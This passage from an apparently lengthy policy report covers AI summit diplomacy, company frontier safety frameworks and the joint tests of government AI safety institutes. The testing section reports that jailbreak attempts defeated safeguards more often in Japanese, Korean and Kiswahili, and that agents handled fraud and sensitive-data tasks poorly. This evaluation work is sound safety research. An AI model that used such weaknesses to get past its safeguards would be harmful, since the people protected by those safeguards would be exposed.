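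That is a guess, and it calls for caution because Brazil and Ireland also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Seoul ministerial statement, though neither had an obvious quarrel with it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that China did not rule out taking part in future. China endorsed the Paris statement nine months later, but that statement contained none of the thresholds the ministers had planned.

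### The companies' promises

The most specific commitments in Seoul came from companies. On the first day, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Zhipu had therefore accepted more detailed obligations than the Chinese government would. Four more joined later: Magic and NVIDIA from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

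In the commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

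One threshold in Anthropic's policy was a model's ability to significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make a biological or similar weapon. If a company with this threshold finds in testing that a new model can do this, it first looks for safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. If no safeguard works, the Seoul promise obliges it to stop.

Two less prominent clauses make the promise easier to check. Outsiders or the company should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so a vague threshold does not satisfy the text. A company that changes its approach must also say so publicly and explain why. But the company itself judges how much risk remains, and the Seoul text provides no penalty for judging too leniently.

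### What the companies did

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported this count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The survey also shows which parts of the Seoul promise the frameworks include.

| Element promised in Seoul | Companies with it in a published framework, December 2025 |
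|---|---|
| Any safety framework | 12 of 20 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 20 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 20 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 20 |
| Conditions for halting both | 6 of 20 |

The six companies in the last row are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all of them also had capability thresholds. The survey records whether an element is present, however weak. The Seoul text also allowed thresholds based on something other than capabilities, so the second row may slightly understate compliance.

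Of the eight companies without a framework, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a policy for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nothing for 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) observes that all three Chinese signatories are in this group, but adds that the problem is not specifically Chinese. Mistral missed a deadline set for a summit in Paris, where it has its headquarters.

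The deadline still seems to have had some effect, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt those. Some of the February documents were thin, and xAI's was only a draft. On 19 February The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 had not fully kept their promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral.

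*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the quality of all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The criteria are stricter than anything the companies accepted in Seoul, and the scores measure documents, which may not match company practice. However, all 12 scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify, a result that bears directly on the Seoul text.

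Some companies then loosened their written commitments. In February 2025 xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give them unredacted publications. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It later removed the figure and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add to what competitors had already created. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, although the Seoul text requires companies to give reasons.

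Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. It thus kept the Seoul clause on transparency while retreating from the more important one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, but seven outside experts assigned the grades, and its account of Google DeepMind and Anthropic fits that of Stelling and colleagues. The four companies that retreated are among the six that had conditions for halting both development and deployment in December. The institute did not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft. It also found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework more than a year after the deadline.

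Competition explains much of the retreat. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals and may not make the world any safer, because those rivals can build the same model a few months later. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing development. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such offer depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that all could verify. In Seoul the companies had promised to stop on their own, but their present position requires a kind of agreement between great powers that the summits have not produced.

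Part of the Seoul promise has become law. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also give one to European regulators. California's attorney general and the EU can enforce these rules whatever happens to the summits. But a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less, and the loose wording that Stelling and colleagues criticise would be hard to enforce.

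### Whether better relations explain the success

The great powers were already on poor terms in 2023, so better relations do not explain the agreement at Bletchley, and it remains relevant to what is possible now. The United States had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022 and shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine the year before, was not among the countries at Bletchley. Governments can evidently endorse such a declaration while barely on speaking terms, since Israel and Türkiye did so four days after Israel ordered its diplomats home from Türkiye and three days before Türkiye recalled its ambassador.

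The argument is stronger if it concerns whether relations are improving or worsening. Three members of President Biden's cabinet visited Beijing between June and August 2023, and on 15 November Biden met President Xi Jinping in California. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to restore contact between their armed forces. With that meeting two weeks away, both governments had a reason to be agreeable at Bletchley. Similarly, during the Cold War, Washington and Moscow tended to start new arrangements when relations were improving.

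China's decisions on whether to endorse the summit statements have followed the content of the texts more closely than the state of its relations with Washington, though three summits are too few to settle the matter. It endorsed the general statements at Bletchley and Paris but not the Seoul ministerial statement, which dealt with thresholds and outside evaluation. Relations were mixed at the time of both Bletchley in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. American and Chinese officials held their first AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul statement, and on the same day Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including 100 percent on electric cars. In February 2025 China endorsed the Paris statement a week after a new American tariff on all Chinese goods took effect.

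Relations between the United States and its friends were better then. The ten countries that agreed on model testing at Bletchley and endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul were the United States and nine of its allies or close partners. Most of the companies that made promises in Seoul answered to the American government, which wanted them to make those promises. The United States has since imposed tariffs on all nine partners.

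## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: why the United States refused one declaration and endorsed the next

In February 2025 the United States refused to endorse the Paris AI summit's declaration. A year later the same administration endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit. Neither text was binding, so the two decisions are fairly direct evidence of what wording on AI the American government would accept while it was leaving many other international bodies.

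### Paris: a broad text and two refusals

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened it to cover jobs, culture, energy and investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* observes that inviting more than 100 countries helped attract investors but made it much harder to agree on a text. Safety became a marginal topic. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes participants hastily organising sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris.

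The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) set out six priorities for civil uses of AI, such as narrowing digital divides and avoiding concentration in the AI market. The practical measures were modest. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The governments that signed the statement also welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and saw a need for other observatories to track AI's effects on jobs.

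In one clause that went a little further, the signatories "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" two UN bodies: a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. UN members had agreed in principle in September 2024 to create both, but had yet to negotiate how either would work.

China endorsed the Paris statement, as did the UN, the OECD and some private bodies, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 2026, is a different document.) Of the 28 states that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, 22 endorsed the Paris statement. The six that did not were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

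Vice President JD Vance spoke for the United States three weeks after taking office. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told the other leaders that he would talk about the opportunity AI offers rather than safety, which had given the Bletchley summit its name. He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard and that the United States would be the partner of choice for countries adopting it. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He criticised the EU's rules on online platforms and data protection by name, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies.

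Vance was open to international cooperation. He asked for international regulatory regimes that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and said the United States did not want to go it alone. He was less warm towards some governments. According to Worldcrunch, he left a dinner at the Élysée Palace just before China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, began to speak. CSIS adds that he did not stay to hear European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who spoke immediately after him at the summit.

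Most of the evidence on why Washington refused the Paris declaration comes from press reports and unnamed officials, whose accounts overlap but do not fully match. Ó hÉigeartaigh relays a report in The Times that the United States had required the text to omit existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity), AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025), by the consultancy DGA Group, mentions reservations about the words "inclusive and sustainable". CSIS reports discomfort with references to diversity and the emphasis on multilateralism. The Wire cites a Financial Times article in which an official also named multilateralism as the obstacle.

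If The Times was right, the French hosts met one of Washington's three demands. The statement omits existential risk but keeps its references to the UN and the environment. Even that omission may not have been a concession, because the opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

The British government said it did not sign because the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* nevertheless attributes it partly to strategic alignment with Washington.

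After Paris, the future of the summit series looked uncertain. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end so that governments could concentrate on UN processes and other existing commitments.

### New Delhi: ninety states and a list of voluntary initiatives

India called the next summit the AI Impact Summit, although DGA Group had understood from senior figures that India meant to restore "safety" to the title. India organized the summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI resources.

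India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) publishes the declaration with the names of its endorsers. In most sections, governments describe a benefit of AI and then take note of a related voluntary initiative. The Global AI Impact Commons is meant to help countries copy each other's successful uses of AI, and the Trusted AI Commons is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. Other initiatives include a network to connect scientific institutions and a platform to spread knowledge about using AI for "social empowerment". Two sets of guiding principles, each with a playbook, cover retraining workers and making AI systems efficient. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and no government accepts a task with a deadline.

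Early reports listed 86 endorsing states, but India kept collecting signatures after the summit. The ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes all 27 EU members, Russia, Ukraine, and every Bletchley signatory except Nigeria and Türkiye. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, whereas only two of them, China and France, had endorsed the Paris statement.

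The United States may have decided late to endorse the New Delhi declaration. On Friday 20 February, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was "huge consensus" and that he was trying to maximise the number of endorsers. Before the declaration came out, Common Dreams reported that the United States would apparently not endorse it. Many people expected the text on Friday, according to Fortune (2026), but it came out late on Saturday, endorsed by both the United States and China.

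India did not use the extra day to weaken the wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, matches the final text almost word for word. This draft was already "revised", according to its cover note, so there was at least one earlier version, which India may have softened for the Americans or for someone else.

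Neither great power appears to have explained its endorsement publicly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, led the American delegation and told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he urged other countries to build their own "sovereign" AI on American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists senior officials from the State and Commerce departments in his delegation. The delegation had come at least partly to sell American technology, which gave it some reason to endorse a harmless declaration.

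China's motives are even less clear. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a participant who found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. China still endorsed the declaration, which favours wider access to AI, open-source applications and respect for national sovereignty. China could easily accept all three, and it had already endorsed a similarly general statement in Paris.

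The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) says the EU was endorsing the text to strengthen its partnership with India, promote innovation and strengthen global AI governance. The EU and the United States endorsed the same declaration within days of taking opposite positions on global AI governance, which the EU wanted to strengthen and the United States rejected.

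### The two texts compared

| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A paragraph on trust and safety; praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits; a note of the voluntary commitments made there | No mention of safety, risk or earlier summits; recognition of "the importance of security in AI systems" |
| United Nations | Commitment to start the UN dialogue and scientific panel; references to General Assembly resolutions and UNESCO | No mention; a general reference to existing international initiatives |
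| Regulation and governance | Support for "coordination in international governance" and respect for international law | Support for "industry-led voluntary measures" and for policy frameworks that enable innovation |
| Environment | AI should be "sustainable for people and the planet"; an international discussion on AI and the environment | Recognition of AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources; support for energy-efficient systems |
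| Rights and equality | Human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity | No mention of any of the three; support for skills and access |
| Market power | A priority of "avoiding market concentration" | No mention; support for affordable access to AI |

The largest change concerns the UN and governance. The word "governance", which appears five times in the Paris statement, does not appear in the New Delhi Declaration. The declaration also drops the clause on the UN dialogue and panel, perhaps because the General Assembly had created both in August 2025 and a promise to start them was no longer needed. It does not welcome the new bodies either, though the drafters could have done so in a sentence.

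The New Delhi declaration dropped little on safety because the Paris declaration had contained little. The governments in Paris praised the earlier summits' work on AI safety but planned no more of it, apart from continuing to address risks to information and working on transparency. They did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm that 22 of them had endorsed at Bletchley. In New Delhi, governments said only that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects".

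The environmental language survived best. In Paris the Americans had reportedly wanted no reference to AI's environmental impact, but a year later they accepted a sentence about its growing demands on natural resources. This may be because the New Delhi text offers efficient systems as the remedy and presents them as cheaper and as a way to spread AI faster, which suits a government that wants more data centres. The declaration also avoids "sustainable" and "inclusive", the two words DGA Group says Washington had objected to. Fortune describes the declaration as built around inclusive, human-centric AI, although neither adjective appears in it.

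Fifty-one of the 58 states that endorsed the Paris statement also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. They included France, which had hosted the Paris summit but did not make the Paris wording a condition of its endorsement. Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its earlier position. It had refused to endorse the Paris statement, saying it was unclear about global governance and weak on national security, yet it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which mentions neither subject.

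### A check from the military summits

The Paris statement explicitly excludes military AI, and the New Delhi text does not mention it. Governments have discussed it at a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, less than two weeks before the New Delhi summit opened. If the United States had become more willing to endorse international texts on AI in general, it could have shown that there.

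The REAIM (2026) text, "Pathways to Action", opens with the view that military AI can and should contribute to peace, and can help commanders protect civilians and comply with the law of war. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* describes 20 principles, in which governments affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command. They also support risk assessments, robust testing and training for personnel, and agree to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security".

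Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the principles at the close of the summit. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45 endorsing countries, including France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States, China, India and Russia are not on the list, though all four endorsed the New Delhi Declaration later that month.

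The earlier REAIM summits on military AI drew more support. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counts more than 50 endorsers for the text agreed in The Hague in 2023 and more than 60 for the one agreed in Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both texts. China endorsed the Hague text but not the Seoul one, and Just Security reports that Beijing objected mainly to a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. A Coruña was the first REAIM summit to end without either country's endorsement, and RSIS doubts there will be another summit.

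The comparison with New Delhi is imperfect, because a government may resist limits on its armed forces more than limits on its technology companies. Still, the military text was also voluntary, and its clause on sharing information left national security to each state's own judgement, yet both great powers declined to endorse it. The difference is that the military text describes how a government's own officers should behave, so a critic could use it to judge a future air strike, which nobody could do with the New Delhi Declaration.

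### Three explanations of the American decision

The content of the texts explains most of the pattern of endorsements. Washington refused the Paris statement and the A Coruña principles but endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which left out nearly all the wording it had reportedly disliked. China followed its pattern from earlier summits, endorsing the general text in New Delhi but declining the more specific military texts in Seoul and A Coruña.

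Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the leaked draft of the Paris statement vague and without firm commitments, and the final text was hardly tougher. Even so, the United States had a reason to refuse it. The General Assembly was about to negotiate the UN dialogue and panel, and if the United States had endorsed the statement in February, other diplomats could have reminded Washington that it had already supported both. The refusal suggests that American officials saw this coming. By the same reasoning, their endorsement of the New Delhi text suggests that they found nothing in it that anyone could use against them.

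A second explanation is that Washington wanted to please its host. In August 2025 the United States had raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. On 2 February 2026 President Trump announced a deal that would reduce the rate to 18 percent. During the New Delhi summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Refusing to endorse India's declaration the next day would have been inconsistent with this new partnership.

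However, good relations with India did not persuade the United States to endorse the Paris text, even though India co-chaired that summit and its prime minister, Narendra Modi, visited the White House two days after it ended. The US refusal at A Coruña is consistent with an explanation based on relations with the host, because Trump had threatened Spain with tariffs in October 2025 over its military spending, but China's decisions are not. China refused Spain's text despite being on good terms with Spain, and endorsed India's despite a long border dispute with India.

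Relations with India could still have decided the matter if Washington was undecided on 20 February. The wording had hardly changed since 10 February, so in that case something else must have persuaded Washington, and the partnership with India is the obvious candidate. But there is little evidence that it was undecided. Common Dreams cites only Kratsios's rejection of global governance for its prediction, and he may have known when he spoke that his government would endorse the declaration.

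The remaining possible explanation is a change in American policy, but the administration had become more hostile to international governance since Paris, which should have made an endorsement less likely. Vance had asked for international regimes of the right kind. Trump then ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, and a year after Vance's speech Kratsios totally rejected global governance. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) presented his position as a continuation of Vance's attempt to move the conversation from safety to opportunity.

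He did not oppose all rules either. Brookings notes that he called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one. MeriTalk reports that he prefers to regulate AI sector by sector, and finds the declaration's framing in line with the administration's positions. The phrase "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" would fit easily into one of his speeches. On this evidence, the summit moved towards an American position that had barely changed.

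American commercial policy had changed more. In Paris, Vance said the administration was still developing an AI action plan. By July 2025 it had published the plan and set up a programme to export American AI systems as complete packages, from chips to applications. Many of the governments in New Delhi were possible customers, and several were also considering cheaper Chinese models. Washington therefore had a new reason to endorse the declaration.

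Most likely, the United States could endorse the New Delhi declaration because of its wording, and chose to because of trade with India and the hope of exports. Two decisions are too few to tell how much trade and hoped-for exports each mattered. But it is hard to imagine the Trump administration endorsing the Paris statement in New Delhi, however friendly its relations with India.

Britain's decisions fit the same account less well. Like the United States, Britain refused the Paris declaration and endorsed the New Delhi one, which supports the Oxford institute's suspicion. But it also endorsed the A Coruña principles when the United States did not, so it was not automatically following Washington.

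### Two readings of New Delhi

On a hopeful reading, New Delhi restored the near-universal agreement that governments had lost in Paris. The United States and China endorsed the same summit text for the first time since Bletchley, and more than three times as many states joined them as had done so there. Brookings considers the American endorsement noteworthy because the Trump administration had criticised multilateral bodies and left several of them, and points out that every G7 country endorsed the text. The summit was also the first in the series to be held in a developing country. Ethiopia, Nepal, Bolivia and dozens of other states that had no part in the Bletchley text endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

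The recovery also helped the summit series continue. Some European officials had wanted to stop after Paris. If other governments had agreed, there would have been no New Delhi meeting for the United States to rejoin. All 27 EU members endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and Switzerland agreed to host the next summit. A forum that keeps rivals attending through a bad period may be useful later, as the OECD's predecessor was after American aid to Europe ended.

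Critics thought the New Delhi declaration conceded too much. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reports complaints that the declaration, which contained no concrete commitment to regulate AI, was too generic to protect the public. Fortune describes the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment, and reports mixed feelings among people who had hoped that middle powers would find a credible way to shape AI.

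Paris had already disappointed some researchers and campaigners. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement because it was vague and lacked ambition, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Both wanted governments to take the dangers of advanced AI more seriously. The Oxford institute, by contrast, welcomed the text as a move away from talk of existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability, inclusivity and work. The New Delhi declaration gave both sides reason for disappointment, because it dropped the last references to safety as well as human rights and the vocabulary of inclusion and sustainability. Work was the main subject on the Oxford list that still had its own section.

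No public draft shows that India gave up wording in exchange for the American endorsement. India had its own reasons to write about access, skills and growth, which matter more to most Indians than a model that might deceive its developers. It also wanted as many endorsers as possible, and a host with that aim will leave out whatever a large country might refuse, even if nobody asks it to.

The hopeful reading is right about participation but much weaker on whether the New Delhi Declaration changes anything. A government that endorsed it can comply by doing nothing, so it would be hard to find one that had broken it or changed its conduct to keep it. The commons and networks might still help countries with little AI of their own, but they would not constrain a developer of frontier models in California or Hangzhou.

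Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned of this outcome after Paris, arguing that trying to combine extreme risks, economic growth and inclusion in one summit would produce watered-down results. He proposed a separate process limited to the security of the most advanced models, and expected the narrower focus to make American support easier to obtain. Neither New Delhi nor A Coruña tested that proposal. A Coruña had a narrow focus and obtained no support from Washington or Beijing, but its subject was what armies may do with AI, whereas he had in mind dangers that both governments want to avoid, such as criminals using a powerful model to attack a power grid.

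## The safety institutes' network and the International AI Safety Report

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government institutes that test advanced AI models. It presented joint test results in Paris in the same week that the United States and Britain, whose institutes are both members, refused to endorse the Paris statement. The network's work has continued through several political disagreements, but the United States now participates less and China has never been a member.

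### Ten members, without China

Britain and the United States created the first two safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and leaders in Seoul agreed to connect such institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), issued in San Francisco on 21 November, names ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They planned to work on research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of other countries. As at Bletchley, they qualified each of the four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

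All the members except Kenya came from the small group, without China, that had agreed on model testing at Bletchley. The Network's membership has not changed since. India announced its own safety institute in January 2025 but has not joined. The same ten members appear in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of a meeting in July 2026.

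### Three joint tests

The Network has published three joint exercises. Their main purpose was to find out whether laboratories in different countries could test the same model and get comparable results.

| Date | Led by | Models | Subject | American role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, performance in 14 languages | Co-led and ran tests |
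| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages); United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking skills | Contributed to the cybersecurity analysis |
| July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud); United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Not named | AI agents, partly in nine languages | None |

The first exercise showed how easily comparisons between institutes' results can go wrong. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, three institutes tested the same model on the same school mathematics problems. The American institute scored it at 96.4 percent, the British at 94.8 and the Singaporean at 89.9. After sharing their code, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different methods to extract the final number. Singapore's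 corrected score was 96.2. If all three countries had restricted models that scored above 90 percent, the original scores would have led to restrictions in the United States and Britain but not in Singapore.

On a reading test, the model scored 82.7 with the American institute, 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with the British one, mainly because the Americans had written more detailed instructions and told it to reason step by step. Debugging could not close the gap, and none of the three had made a mistake. A regulator who wants to know what a model can do at its best would prefer the American method, while one interested in ordinary use might not.

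The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against "jailbreaking" (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models tested gave an acceptable response to only about half of these attempts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

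A third AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers checked its grades. The reviewers disagreed with it on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The tested model gave a warning and then practical advice. The grading model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the advice seemed to encourage the test.

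Some disagreements came from law rather than language. The Canadian reviewers, who handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test copyright protection in Canada, because the copyright had expired there. An international AI safety test would need either common rules on what counts as harm or a separate version for each country.

The third exercise covered agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass rate of about 40 percent in English for tasks involving fraud or sensitive information. The best result for either model in any language was about 57 percent. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not operate a tool. The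 two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on between 15 and 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

In the cybersecurity part, the testers varied the agents' settings to see which affected the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), led to almost no extra successes. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, hurt one of the two models. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, says it was Model F. One of the two accounts probably has the labels swapped.

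These exercises changed how the institutes work. Before the second one, they agreed on a common software framework for the cybersecurity tests, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time. But it also warns against treating the results as a sign that any system is unsafe or fit for release. There is no public evidence that a developer delayed or changed a model because of a joint test.

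The work also depended heavily on two members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's documented role and found that only Singapore and Britain had led and run models in all three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third, but Singapore ran them. Neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as having run a model in any of the exercises. The published reports may understate what the smaller participants did, but it is unclear who would organise a fourth exercise if Singapore and Britain lost interest.

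As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later joint exercise by the Network. Two members, the Singaporean and Korean institutes, have continued on a smaller scale, for which they needed only each other's agreement. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they followed up the third exercise by testing how agents handle sensitive data in 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival.

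### What the new names changed

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government wanted it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and serious crime, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. Its subject narrowed, but the institute kept its staff and continued to test frontier models.

The American changes went further. The US AI Safety Institute was founded to study the risks of AI and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the additional job of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed tracking competition with China and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S.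 AI" among the centre's focus areas.

In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its leadership has been less stable than its testing programme. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there, including Michael Kratsios, who had led the American delegation in New Delhi.

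Much of the technical work has nevertheless continued. The centre remains part of NIST, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing. The centre is seeking comments until February 2027 on draft methods for measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. NIST has also published on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. American officials can study publicly available Chinese models, but because China is outside the Network, they have no Chinese institute to compare results with.

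At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would become Network Coordinator, a role it still appears to hold. The United States had been the Network's first chair.

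The new name fits what the members were already doing, since all three joint exercises had been mostly about measurement. It may also have made it easier for the United States to stay. American officials did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, but in early 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, publicised the Network's agreed testing practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

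In July 2026 the Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for outside organisations that test models. According to UK AISI, it covers the settings used to generate answers and the criteria used to score them, two things that had made the first exercise's results hard to compare. The guidance also builds on an American guideline, NIST AI 800-2, so the United States can influence how other countries test AI even when its officials do not join the tests. The members intend to write more guidance, particularly on agents. The Paris Call of November 2026 relies on the Network for technical work.

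### Who has to agree to what

Governments had to agree to create the Network, choose its members and change its name. The joint tests required much less agreement between governments, because anyone can download Llama, Mistral Large or Gemma 2, and the institutes could test them without asking a company or negotiating a declaration. The institutes did need staff, computing power and a willingness to share code. Even the third exercise, which the Americans did not take part in, used a version of a hacking benchmark that the American centre had written and published.

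In most countries, however, an institute needs the developer's permission to test a model before its release. The American and British institutes had that permission when they jointly tested an Anthropic model in late 2024, which Hersey's *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (2024) treats as one of the first real signs of collaboration. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports newer American agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover testing before and after release, and build on earlier agreements that the centre had renegotiated to follow the commerce secretary's directions. None of this required a summit, but it did require the approval of one government and a few companies.

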